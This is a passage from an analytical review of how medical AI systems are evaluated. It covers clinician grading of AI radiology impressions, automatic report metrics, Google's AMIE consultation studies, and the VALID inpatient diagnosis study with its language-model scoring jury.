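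The graders in all the studies so far were radiologists, but the people who act on a report are usually other doctors. *Comparison of AI-Generated Radiology Impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used both as graders. It covered 200 reports on CT scans of cancer patients, not chest X-rays, and studied only the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report. Each report had three impressions: one by the original radiologist, one by a commercial model that the company Rad AI had tuned on that radiologist's past reports, and one by GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Both models worked from the written findings, without the scan.

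Ten clinicians compared the versions without knowing the source: the four original radiologists, three independent radiologists and three oncologists. The groups reached different conclusions.

| Gap in preference, percentage points | Original radiologists | Independent radiologists | Oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human version over Rad AI's | 9.0 | −1.3 | −5.4 |
| Human version over GPT-4.1's | 48.5 | 28.7 | −3.3 |
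| Rad AI's version over GPT-4.1's | 39.5 | 30.0 | 2.1 |

A negative figure means that the group preferred the second version named. The original radiologists slightly preferred their own impressions to Rad AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They graded them at least six months after the last scan, though some may still have recognized their own style. Independent radiologists showed no such preference. Both groups of radiologists strongly disliked GPT-4.1's impressions, which averaged 75 words compared with 41 for the human ones, and scored them about 1.3 out of 3 for conciseness. The oncologists had no significant preference among the three versions and rated GPT-4.1's slightly clearer than the others. With only three oncologists, the study could easily have missed a modest preference.

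The radiologists' scores alone would have led a hospital to reject GPT-4.1 for this task, but the oncologists' scores gave little reason to do so. Both groups rated potential harm as low for all three versions, so their scores gave little cause for concern about safety.

Members of the same group often disagreed as well. Phadke and colleagues measured this on 40 cases per group with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also works when not every grader scores every case. Among independent radiologists, alpha was 0.67 for conciseness but only 0.03 for both correctness and the preferred version. Among oncologists, it was −0.09 for clinical usefulness. In both groups, alpha for the likelihood and extent of harm was between 0.05 and 0.12.

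Phadke and colleagues argue that these differences mostly reflect legitimate variation in judgment, and they gave graders no joint training to avoid suppressing it. Their argument is persuasive for length and preference but weaker for correctness, where two radiologists who disagree about a fact can't both be right. But correctness scores averaged between 2.80 and 2.88 out of 3, so part of the low alpha comes from scores clustering near the maximum. Rad AI funded the study and employed several of its authors, though according to the paper it had no role in the clinical scoring.

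### How closely automatic metrics follow radiologists

If radiologists disagree this much, an automatic metric has no single verdict to match, but it can still be tested against their combined ranking. *ClinFusion* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did this with reports from four AI systems on 300 cases (100 chest X-rays and 200 CT scans). After looking at the scans, six radiologists ranked the unlabelled reports on accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.67. If all six ranked every case, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.60 between pairs of radiologists, much higher than in the MAIRA-X study. Ranking four reports side by side is easier than scoring one on its own, particularly when the systems differ clearly in quality.

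Yuan and colleagues then compared the radiologists' rankings with those of eleven automatic metrics. The best metric reached a Kendall's tau of 0.51, which means that, ignoring ties, it ranked two reports in the same order as the radiologists about three times in four. Its top-ranked report matched the radiologists' in 55.5% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. A developer could use such a metric to compare versions of a model across hundreds of cases, where many of its errors would average out, but for a single patient its top choice would differ from the radiologists' nearly half the time.

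The best metric was the team's own, which differs from older ones in two ways. First, the team extracts from the hospital's report why the patient had the scan and which parts of the body to cover, and gives these details to the model that writes the new report. Without them, a model may describe an organ that the radiologist had no reason to mention, and the metric cannot determine whether the extra finding is invented. Second, a language model sorts the report's claims into matched, missed and invented findings.

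The sorting step addresses two faults in RadGraph-F1, a common metric that extracts medical terms from both reports and counts the overlap. RadGraph-F1 gives no credit when one report has "the liver appears enlarged" and the other has the equivalent "hepatomegaly is present". It also favors longer reports, which mention more terms and so match more of them by chance. When Yuan and colleagues tested a wordier version of one model's output on one set of X-rays, its RadGraph-F1 score rose from 16.3 to 33.0, while its score on the new metric fell from 36.7 to 33.6.

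This result is limited because the same team built both the winning metric and the system that the radiologists ranked highest. The metric also still treats the hospital's report as correct, although reviewers at Mayo found at least one error in about 15% of such reports. All four ranked systems were AI models, so the test shows how well the metric ranks models but not how it would compare a model with a radiologist.

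A good metric score also does not establish that a report is safe. Mondal and colleagues scored their model with GREEN, the model judge that counts significant errors, and got 0.33 on the Boston X-rays. MAIRA-2, Microsoft's predecessor to MAIRA-X, scored 0.25 on the same cases, although it was run without the earlier scans it was designed to use. The new model was a third better than a leading system by this measure, but the first radiologist judged that its reports carried an immediate risk in 48 of 100 cases.

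## Specialists grading a consultation that includes images: Google's AMIE

In a primary care consultation, the doctor has to question the patient, decide which image or test result would help, and explain what it shows, whereas a radiologist reporting on a chest X-ray starts with the image already taken. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system built on the company's Gemini language models, holds such consultations by text chat. In 2025 Google added the ability to ask for images and interpret them. Specialists graded that version above primary care physicians on most criteria. In a later study with real patients, a text-only version of AMIE did not have this lead.

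### An exam with actors as patients

The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) tests how a medical student or doctor deals with a patient, which written questions can't test. Candidates move between timed stations, where an actor plays a patient from a script while the candidate takes a history, examines the patient, interprets a test result or gives advice. An examiner marks the performance against a checklist. Every candidate sees the same scripted cases, so differences in marks should reflect how well the candidates did.

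Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, ran a version of this exam by text chat, with AMIE and physicians as the candidates. Two organisations that hold such exams in Canada and India helped write 105 scenarios around three kinds of image:

- skin photographs, from a public collection contributed by internet users with skin complaints
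- ECG tracings (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), from a public research dataset
- clinical documents such as laboratory reports, which the exam organisations invented for the study

The team picked skin photographs and ECGs with ambiguous diagnoses, and specialists checked that reaching the diagnosis required both the image and the patient's history. For half the ECG and document cases, the actors sent a smartphone photograph of a computer screen, to imitate the poor-quality pictures that patients often send. Some scenarios were normal cases.

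For each scenario, the same actor had two consultations, one with AMIE and one with one of 19 physicians from India and Canada, in random order and without knowing which was which. There were 210 consultations in total. The number of actors is given as 25 in the paper's abstract but 20 in its methods section. Afterwards the actor filled in a questionnaire about the experience. AMIE and the physicians each filled in a form with 3 to 10 possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, a management plan, and the main findings in the image.

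Eighteen specialists in dermatology, cardiology and internal medicine then graded the consultations in their own field. Three of them graded each consultation independently, making 630 gradings in total, or about 35 per specialist. They had the transcript, the form, the images and the scenario with its correct diagnosis, but were not told whether a person or a model had conducted the consultation.

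### What actors and specialists can each judge

The team wrote a new rubric for the images. Specialists judged whether the image was good enough to support a clinical decision, whether the doctor referred to it, and whether a reasonable clinician would have asked for more images and, if so, how fully the doctor had asked for them. They also rated how accurately the doctor identified the important findings, whether the doctor used the image properly in reasoning, and how accurately the doctor answered the patient's questions about it. Finally, they checked the form and the conversation separately for findings that were not in the image, and marked whether each one was clinically significant.

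Actors answered only two questions about the image: how well the doctor addressed what they wanted to know, and how clearly the doctor explained the findings. They can judge this well, along with politeness, listening and empathy, because they took part in the conversation. But they can't tell whether the doctor read an ECG correctly, so they could give full marks to a clear explanation of a wrong reading. Specialists can check the reading, but must infer from a transcript how the conversation felt to the patient.

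The rubric also favours doctors who put their observations into words. In one skin case, AMIE summarised the photographs and related them to what the patient had said earlier, while the physician used the photographs without mentioning them. Saab and colleagues argue that explicit comments are useful because they let the patient know that the picture arrived and that the doctor looked at the right part of it. That is a reasonable defence of the question as a test of communication, but the question is a weaker test of image reading, since a physician who says less may have seen just as much.

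### Where AMIE did better, and where it did not

Saab and colleagues report that AMIE did better than the physicians on 7 of 9 criteria for handling images and on 29 of 32 other criteria. These 36 results are not independent, because the criteria overlap. For example, an actor who enjoyed a conversation would probably give it higher marks for politeness, listening and empathy.

| Criterion | Judge | AMIE compared with physicians |
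|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in the list, all cases | Language model | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Correct diagnosis, clinical documents | Language model | Better |
| Correct diagnosis, skin photographs | Language model | No significant difference |
| Correct diagnosis, ECGs | Language model | No significant difference |
| Identifying the findings in the image | Specialists | Better in all three specialties (p < 0.001) |
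| Using the image in reasoning | Specialists | Better in all three specialties (p < 0.05) |
| Reporting findings that are not there | Specialists | No significant difference |
| Explaining the image to the patient | Actors | Better (p < 0.01) |
| Politeness, listening, empathy, trustworthiness | Actors | Better (p < 0.01) |

The diagnosis results, which are the most important for safety, came from a language model that compared each listed diagnosis with the correct one, not from the specialists. AMIE had a clear advantage overall, but of the three kinds of image, the advantage was statistically significant only for clinical documents, which are pictures of text. Saab and colleagues suggest the smaller number of cases in each group may explain this. ECGs were also hard for AMIE. When the team had it talk to simulated patients, its first diagnosis was right in 28% of ECG cases, compared with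 98% of document cases.

Cardiologists nevertheless rated AMIE's ECG interpretations significantly higher than the physicians'. Both results can be true because a doctor can describe an ECG well and still name the wrong disease. But a hospital that saw only the cardiologists' ratings would expect a bigger improvement in diagnosis than the study found.

The team also found that both AMIE and the physicians were more accurate when specialists judged that they had used the image properly, and took this as evidence that the scenarios tested image reading. But the specialists knew the correct diagnosis, so they may have been more willing to approve of reasoning that led to it, which would produce some of the same pattern.

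### What the majority vote conceals

The main results do not include a kappa or an ICC for the specialists. For each scenario and criterion, the team identified which consultation each of the three specialists had rated higher and took the majority verdict. It recorded a tie if at least two specialists rated the consultations equally or if the three were evenly divided.

A majority vote makes a modest preference look firmer. Suppose there are no ties and each specialist independently prefers AMIE with probability $p$. The majority prefers AMIE with probability

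$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p$ = 0.6, that is about 65%. All three specialists would agree in only 28% of scenarios and split two to one in the other 72%. The published verdicts look the same whether the vote was unanimous or split.

The team compared pairs of specialists in data from an earlier text-only study to test its automated grader. For information gathering, the management plan and invented facts, the grader's ranking of consultations matched one specialist's about as often as a second specialist's did. This result supports using the grader to compare versions of AMIE, but if two specialists often disagree, their level of agreement is an easy standard to meet.

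### Typed consultations and scripted patients

Primary care physicians don't usually diagnose people by typing, which is the only way a chatbot does it, and Saab and colleagues accept that the format may have held the physicians back. They also point out that doctors and patients already exchange messages and photographs, particularly in low- and middle-income countries.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later Google study, compared a video version of AMIE with ten physicians who spoke to the patients instead of typing. It used 100 new scenarios, again with actors as patients. Twenty other physicians graded the consultations and rated AMIE as good as the physicians or better at history-taking, diagnosis, management and physical examination. AMIE's good results therefore don't depend entirely on the chat format. But no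 physicians typed in this study, so we can't tell from it whether typing had lowered physicians' grades in the chat study. The actors had preferred AMIE for rapport in the chat study, but they preferred the physicians once they could hear them, even though the team had asked the physicians to keep their cameras off.

The problem with scripts is harder to fix. Saab and colleagues wrote the patients' histories to fit existing pictures and acknowledge that these histories may not match what happened to the people pictured. An actor has the relevant facts on screen throughout the chat, while a real patient may forget a drug, misdescribe a pain or come about something else. The video study could use only signs that an actor can imitate, such as a tremor, and it left out skin conditions. Saab and colleagues say that AMIE needs testing in real care and is not ready for clinical use. Google's parent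 company, Alphabet, funded their study, and all the authors were current or former employees.

### Real patients in Boston

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a newer version of AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced its journal publication in October. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, while a physician watched by screen-sharing. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them attended the appointment. This version of AMIE worked only with text, so the study can't show whether the high marks for reading images would carry over to a clinic.

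Eight weeks after each visit, three internists used the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. Other internists, three per case, then graded AMIE's list of diagnoses and management plan against those of the physician who had seen the patient. The table shows how many of the 98 cases got the top mark, by the median of the three grades.

| | AMIE | Physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
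| List of possible diagnoses | 59 | 66 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 | 0.004 |

AMIE's lead on diagnosis and management in the actor studies did not carry over to this study. Graders who compared the two lists of diagnoses side by side preferred the physician's in 18 cases and AMIE's in 13, and rated the other 67 equal. Part of the change may come from letting physicians work normally, which Brodeur and colleagues set out to do because earlier AMIE studies had restricted them to text. But the physicians also had an advantage over AMIE because they could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. The study can't separate these effects, and with 98 cases it could have missed moderate differences in either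 direction.

Using the median grade also hides disagreement. If one internist rated a plan unsafe and the other two rated it very safe, the plan counts as very safe. Even so, the median safety grade was unfavourable for two of AMIE's plans and none of the physicians'.

AMIE's first diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of the 98 cases, and its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88. The physicians can't be scored fairly in the same way, because in 35 cases the final diagnosis was the treating physician's own, with no test or specialist to confirm it.

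The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat under the study's safety rules. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3%, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats (0.97 to the power of 100). The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Brodeur and colleagues describe three times when a supervisor clarified or corrected something, such as a wrong date for an operation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), an article about the published version, gives the number as up to six.

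Physicians reading the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, including empathy. The patients' ratings also tended to be lower than those of actors in earlier studies, most consistently on trust. Fewer than half of the patients thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings may reflect a basic limit of testing with actors, who have no private medical history to protect and will not have to live with the results of the advice.

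### Can graders recognise the chatbot?

Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists, who read whole transcripts, may have recognized AMIE by its style. The Boston team tried to prevent this by having Gemini rewrite every management plan, including the physicians', to sound like a chatbot, with two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps. They also cut the longer list of diagnoses in each case to the length of the shorter one, which was usually the physician's.

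Brodeur and colleagues then asked the graders to guess which output was AMIE's. The graders guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. The researchers present the 59% as a sign that the blinding was robust, but they count every case without a guess as a failure to identify AMIE. When the graders did guess, they were right about 70% of the time (59 / 84), compared with 50% expected by chance. Random guesses in the same 84% of cases would have been right in 42% of all cases, below the study's 95% confidence interval of 49% to 69%.

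The disguise was therefore only partial. Nothing was rewritten in the image study, so its specialists could probably recognise AMIE more often. This isn't a reason to discount AMIE's high marks, because recognising a chatbot can lower its grade as well as raise it.

Reviewers checked 30 of AMIE's rewritten outputs and flagged three clinically significant changes to the content, compared with none in 30 of the physicians' outputs. Shortening the lists also meant that the graders did not see AMIE's diagnoses as the patients and their physicians had seen them.

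### Putting a physician between AMIE and the patient

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google tried a more cautious arrangement, again with patient actors. AMIE took the history but gave no individual medical advice. It then drafted a note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviewed both and decided what to authorise. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE gave the reviewing physician better histories, diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care physicians did in the same role. AMIE was a good assistant in the simulation, but this result alone does not show how many of its errors a busy reviewer would catch.

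The Boston physicians received AMIE's summary before a real visit. They returned surveys for 60 cases and had read the summary in 44. They found it helpful in 33 of those and somewhat harmful in one. The study had no comparable group of patients who went without the chat, so it can't show whether the chat improved care. A randomised study could, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces one with Included Health, an American healthcare provider.

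## Expert panels as the reference standard: the VALID study in South Africa

In the Boston study of AMIE, three internists had to settle each patient's final diagnosis before anyone could grade the AI's. In VALID, a study at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, pairs of specialists similarly agreed on an answer for each of 300 inpatients, whose files included scans, laboratory results and notes. The researchers used those answers to score ten multimodal models and the hospital's own doctors. A jury of three language models did nearly all the scoring. Other clinicians then rechecked some of the scores and some of the specialists' answers, which gives evidence of how reliable each is.

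### What the panels did

For *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) collected 539 complete cases from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital. The median file held about 90 images and the largest held 1,272, because one CT or MRI scan produces many images. Specialists need a long time to read such a file, and time and cost limited the panels to 300 cases.

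The researchers chose 161 of the 300 cases, the discordant subset, because the models' diagnoses disagreed most seriously with the one the ward doctors had recorded. They did not use that criterion for the other 139, the balanced subset. The 300 cases therefore contain a higher proportion of disputed diagnoses than the hospital's ordinary workload, and the balanced subset is the better guide to routine care.

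The two physicians on each panel read the whole file and agreed on the main and secondary diagnoses, the differential (conditions worth considering at admission) and the reasoning behind them. They also recorded whether they agreed with the ward's diagnosis, and panels agreed with it in 163 of the 300 cases. Finally, they scored one randomly chosen model's answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

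Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 diagnostic studies that used expert panels. Of the studies that gave a panel size, 46% had used two members. Only 29 of the 81 explained how the panel handled disagreements. Two people can't settle a dispute by majority vote, so one confident member may decide the answer.

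Discussion can also make a diagnosis look more certain than it is. In a pilot with 11 written cases of suspected brain degeneration, *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (2014) found that agreement among three experts rose from 52% before discussion to 94% after it. Their average confidence was 85% before the discussion and did not increase.

VALID checked its panels in two ways. Re-scoring panels graded 30 of the models' diagnoses a second time to test whether other doctors would give the same marks. Tie-breaker panels, made up of the most senior physicians, diagnosed 20 of the patients again to test the reference standard.

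### Ten models against the ward

The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and were current in late 2025. The table shows five of them, with the jury's original scores out of 5. The composite score weights diagnosis and patient safety at 40% each and differential diagnosis at 20%.

| | Diagnosis | Differential | Safety | Composite | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.36 | 3.04 | 3.50 | 3.35 | 288 |
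| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 3.29 | 2.64 | 3.43 | 3.22 | 298 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.17 | 2.92 | 3.34 | 3.19 | 287 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 2.98 | 2.56 | 3.06 | 2.93 | 288 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.91 | 2.57 | 2.98 | 2.87 | 195 |
| Ward doctors | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.54 | 2.50 | 300 |

All ten models scored above the ward doctors on average. According to Bassett and colleagues, the models beat the ward's diagnosis in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. On the composite score, the models averaged 3.20 and the ward 2.63 in the balanced subset, and 3.01 and 2.39 in the discordant subset, so the choice of cases does not explain the lead. The models also led on diagnosis and safety, so the ward's low score for differentials doesn't explain it either.

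But the ward doctors were graded on what they wrote down. They recorded diagnoses in a busy hospital, without setting out their reasoning, while the panels wrote full answers for a research project. A doctor who treated the patient correctly but made a brief note could lose marks for leaving out a secondary diagnosis. The safety score is also a hypothetical estimate of the risk if care had followed the model's or the ward's diagnosis rather than the panel's. It does not measure what happened to the patient.

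A model's price was a poor guide to its quality. Medical Brief's *SA doctors beaten by AI in hospital study* reports that the models cost between 1 and 50 US cents a case, compared with about $40 for a pair of experts. GPT-5 Mini cost about 2 cents a case and scored within 5% of the best model. Companies charge by the token, a unit of text or image data, and Gemini 3 Pro was the most expensive per case because it used about five times as many tokens as other models.

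The two Claude models answered only about 65% of cases, mostly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time. The researchers averaged each model's scores over the cases it answered, so unanswered cases didn't lower its score. The results barely changed when they compared all ten models on the 195 cases that every model answered. But a hospital using either Claude model would have had no answer for about a third of its patients, including many of those with the most images.

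### The unreadable radiology reports

One of VALID's most informative results came from a mistake. The researchers had given the models each radiologist's report as an image of 128 by 128 pixels, which was too small to read. They discovered this while analysing the tie-breaker cases and ran the models again with legible reports. The models had the scans both times, so the difference between the two runs shows what the radiologists' reports added.

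Six of the seven models in this comparison improved, by about 6% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 2.90 to 3.28 on a composite score that also included reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 did not improve. The reports evidently contained information that most of the models had not extracted from the scans.

VALID's results therefore describe models working with a radiologist's help, and a hospital short of radiologists should not expect quite the same performance. The study doesn't show how much the scans contributed, because the researchers did not fully test the models with legible reports but no images. In a few trials with unreadable reports and no scans, models sometimes invented diagnoses, a milder version of the problem Gu and colleagues found with missing images.

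The mistake also shows a weakness of automated grading, because the jury could score thousands of answers without anyone noticing that the models had been unable to read part of the file. The researchers found the fault when they looked closely at 20 cases.

### How the jury scored

Grading ten models on 300 cases, with four scores per answer, requires about 12,000 scores, far more than the panels could give. A jury of three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, gave them instead, as described in *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026). Each juror scored independently, and the researchers averaged the results.

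The jurors saw the answer they were grading and the panel's answer. They did not see the patient's file or know which model had produced the answer. They gave four scores from 1 to 5:

- diagnosis: how well the main and secondary diagnoses matched the panel's, in either order
- differential: how well the list of possible conditions matched, with marks off for omissions and for extra conditions
- clinical reasoning: how well the explanation matched the panel's
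- patient safety: the risk to the patient if care followed this diagnosis instead of the panel's, where 1 meant that critical harm was likely and 5 that the risk was minimal

All three jurors were also among the ten contestants, so they could have favoured their own answers. Rouillard and colleagues tested for this and found that a juror scored answers from its own company's models at most 0.04 points higher on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

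The jury was much harsher than the panels. It scored the same answers 0.9 points lower for diagnosis and safety, 1.0 lower for reasoning and 1.3 lower for the differential. One likely reason is that the jurors could compare an answer only with the panel's wording, so they may have marked down a different diagnosis that a specialist who had read the file could recognise as reasonable for that patient. Rouillard and colleagues suggest that telling the jury the patient's age would help in some cases, and point out that standard diagnosis codes can be too coarse to express what a doctor meant.

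The re-scoring panels partly test this explanation, because they too worked from the first panel's answer without the full file. They scored reasoning 0.67 points lower than the first panels did, so missing the file may account for much of the jury's low reasoning scores. They scored safety only 0.10 points lower, which suggests that the jury's low safety scores probably have another cause as well. However, with 30 diagnoses, the true safety gap could be well over half a point in either direction.

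### Recalibrating the scores

Rouillard and colleagues used isotonic regression to align the jury's scores with the panels'. This method replaces each jury score with the value that best fits the panels' scores, while ensuring that adjusted scores never fall as jury scores rise.

In an invented example, a juror and a panel both score the same 50 diagnoses for safety, and the juror gives each of the five marks to ten diagnoses.

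| Juror's score | Panel's average for those ten diagnoses | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The panel's average mostly rises with the juror's score, but it falls from 3.4 to 3.2 between the second and third rows. That would break the rule, so the method pools the 20 diagnoses in those rows and gives each one their average, 3.3. The adjustment raises the juror's overall average from 3.0 to 3.7, which matches the panel's.

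The researchers did this separately for each juror and each of the four scores, fitting 12 regressions to 330 diagnoses that the first panels had scored, 300 from models and 30 from the ward. To check that the adjustment would work on new cases, they repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The adjustment removed the average gap between the jury's scores and the panels' scores.

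However, the method can hide dangerous diagnoses because it replaces a score with an average. In the invented example, the panel might have given a 1 to four of the ten diagnoses in the top row and a 4 to the other six, which also averages 2.8. All ten would then have an adjusted score of 2.8, and the four that the panel considered most dangerous would look middling.

On the VALID jury's original scores, between 10% and 18% of each model's answers and 22% of the ward's fell below 2, the level the researchers treated as a severe risk. (They describe the measure as the safety score in one place and the composite in another.) After recalibration they used a cut-off of 2.5, and the rate fell below 3% for the ward and every model. Part of the drop came from the new cut-off, which they say is equivalent to about 1.5 on the original scale rather than 2. But recalibration also narrowed the spread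 between best and worst from 29% to 13%. Recalibrated scores are useful for comparing averages with the panels' marks, but a hospital looking for dangerous answers should not rely on them.

### Does the jury agree with doctors as well as other doctors do?

Rouillard and colleagues compared the marks of both the jury and the re-scoring panels with those of the first panels, using weighted kappa and Spearman's correlation. Spearman's correlation, like Kendall's tau, depends only on the order in which two graders rank the answers. It is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

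| Agreement with the first panels | Spearman, jury | Spearman, re-scoring panels | Kappa, jury | Kappa, re-scoring panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Differential | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury does better than the re-scoring panels in every row, but its figures are based on about 330 diagnoses and theirs on 30. For safety, the 95% confidence interval for the re-scoring panels' correlation is −0.09 to 0.59, which includes nearly all of the jury's interval of 0.43 to 0.61.

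A fairer comparison uses only the 30 diagnoses that both groups scored. Rouillard and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of these and counted how often the jury agreed better with the first panels. By Spearman's correlation, it did so in 99.7% of resamples for reasoning, 90% for safety and 76% for diagnosis. By kappa, the figures were 87%, 61% and 39%. This is strong evidence that the jury ranked answers for reasoning more like the first panels, but the safety result depends on the statistic. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

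The re-scoring panels also had a harder task than the first panels, which had read the file and written the reference answer. The re-scorers had only that answer to go by. Their low agreement shows how well a second group of doctors could reproduce the first group's marks by comparing two pieces of text, not how far two panels would differ if both had read the file.

The jury was doing the same comparison, so its success is evidence that models can compare a diagnosis with a given answer, but not that they can tell whether that answer is right. Like the text measures used for X-ray reports, the jury would mark a model down for a correct finding that was missing from the reference.

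The jury's scores for individual answers were rough. Even after recalibration, its safety scores had a root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, of about 1.3 points against the panels' scores. That is a large error on a five-point scale. The jury was better at ranking whole models, because errors on individual answers average out. Its ranking of the eight models and model versions that Rouillard and colleagues compared had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the panels' ranking, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order.

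### The small numbers behind the severe errors

Rouillard and colleagues also report that the jury made severe errors in judging the risk to patients at a rate of 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for the re-scoring panels. They estimate a 96.3% probability that the jury was truly better. They do not state how many diagnoses each percentage covers, so it is hard to tell how strongly the result supports replacing doctors with models as graders.

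The re-scoring panels graded only 30 diagnoses, so the 16.7% error rate represents at most five errors. If the rate covers only some of those diagnoses, it could represent two errors in 12 or one in 6. The jury's 4.2% would fit 4 errors in 95 or 14 in 330.

The published probability points to the smaller numbers. A standard Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, gives these results:

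| Re-scoring panels' errors | Jury's errors | Probability that the jury's true rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 4 in 95 | 94.8% |
| 2 in 12 | 4 in 95 | 96.4% |
| 5 in 30 | 14 in 330 | Over 99% |

The middle row is closest to the published 96.3%, although Rouillard and colleagues may have calculated theirs differently. If that row is right, one fewer error would have halved the re-scoring panels' error rate to 8.3%. The 95% confidence interval for 2 errors in 12 runs from about 2% to 48%, so the doctors' true error rate could be lower than the jury's.

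The jury's strictness may also have lowered its rate of severe errors. A grader that marks everything a point lower will rarely call a dangerous diagnosis safe, but will raise more false alarms about safe ones. To the extent that the severe errors were missed dangers, the low rate could reflect harsh marking rather than good judgment. For both groups, an error means only that their score differed from the first panel's.

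### When the panel is wrong

To test the first panels' answers, the researchers picked the 20 cases where the models had scored worst against those answers, and tie-breaker panels of senior physicians made new diagnoses. The jury then scored the diagnoses from the models, the ward and the first panels against the senior physicians' diagnoses.

| | Composite score against the senior panels' diagnoses |
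|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 3.22 |
| Average of the ten models | 2.94 |
| First panels | 2.57 |
| Ward doctors | 2.25 |

Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first panels, though several were only slightly ahead. Bassett and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that three top models they had named in advance were, as a group, really better than the panels in these cases. Some failures attributed to the models were therefore probably failures by the panels. The severe-risk rates of 10% to 18% must include some of these, so they may overstate how often the models were dangerous.

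An imperfect reference lowers a good model's score in a predictable way. Suppose the panel is right with probability $a$ and the model with probability $m$, their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. The model's measured accuracy is then

$$a \times m$$

If the panel and the model are each right 90% of the time, the model appears to be right 81% of the time. A perfect model would score only 90%, but a model that gave the same wrong answers as the panel in exactly the same cases would score 100%. A fallible panel can therefore rank a model that shares its mistakes above a more accurate one.

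The 20 cases can't show that the models are better than specialists in general, because they were chosen for the models' rejection of the panel's answer, and panels are more likely to be wrong in such cases. Suppose the panels were wrong in 30 of the 300 cases, and the models rejected the panel's answer in 18 of those 30 and in 14 of the other 270. The panels would be wrong in 10% of all cases but in 56% of the cases where the models rejected their answer (18 of 32).

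This problem also arises in medical testing when researchers use a third test to settle disagreements between a new test and an imperfect reference. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019) notes that experts usually advise against this procedure, called discrepancy analysis, because it gives biased estimates. The VALID researchers acknowledge that their 20 cases were not a random sample and call the result only indicative, yet they also describe it as strong additional evidence for the best models. The result is strong evidence that panels make mistakes, but it gives only a weak indication of how often they do.

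The unreadable radiology reports complicate the result further. The researchers discovered the problem while analysing these 20 cases, so they had probably chosen them using answers from models that could not read the reports. Some of those answers may have been wrong for that reason alone. The researchers then gave the models a second attempt with legible reports, but did not give the first panels a second attempt.

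The senior physicians could also be wrong. On these cases, the best model's diagnoses matched theirs only moderately, scoring 3.29 out of 5. The researchers could have estimated how often the first panels erred overall by asking senior panels to diagnose a random sample of the 300 cases too. Follow-up records, such as later test results or the response to treatment, would have been a better check where they existed.

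### Sending experts the doubtful cases

When experts can't review every patient, Rouillard and colleagues propose using the jury to find those whose diagnosis is most likely to be wrong. VALID chose its discordant subset this way. Several models diagnose each patient from the file, and the jury scores their answers for safety, using the ward's diagnosis as the reference. A low score means that the models' diagnoses differ from the ward's in a way that could harm the patient. Experts then review the cases with the lowest scores.

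This reverses the jury's usual role, since the ward's diagnosis is the one being checked. In the 300 panel cases, the panel disagreed with the ward more often as the jury's score fell, and the relation was roughly linear. The panel physicians had read the full file, so this result is better evidence for the method than a comparison between models would be.

Rouillard and colleagues' second piece of support is weaker. When the jury scored the ward's diagnoses against the panel's, it gave lower safety marks in cases where the panel had disagreed with the ward. That result is almost automatic, because the jury was measuring how far the ward's answer was from the panel's.

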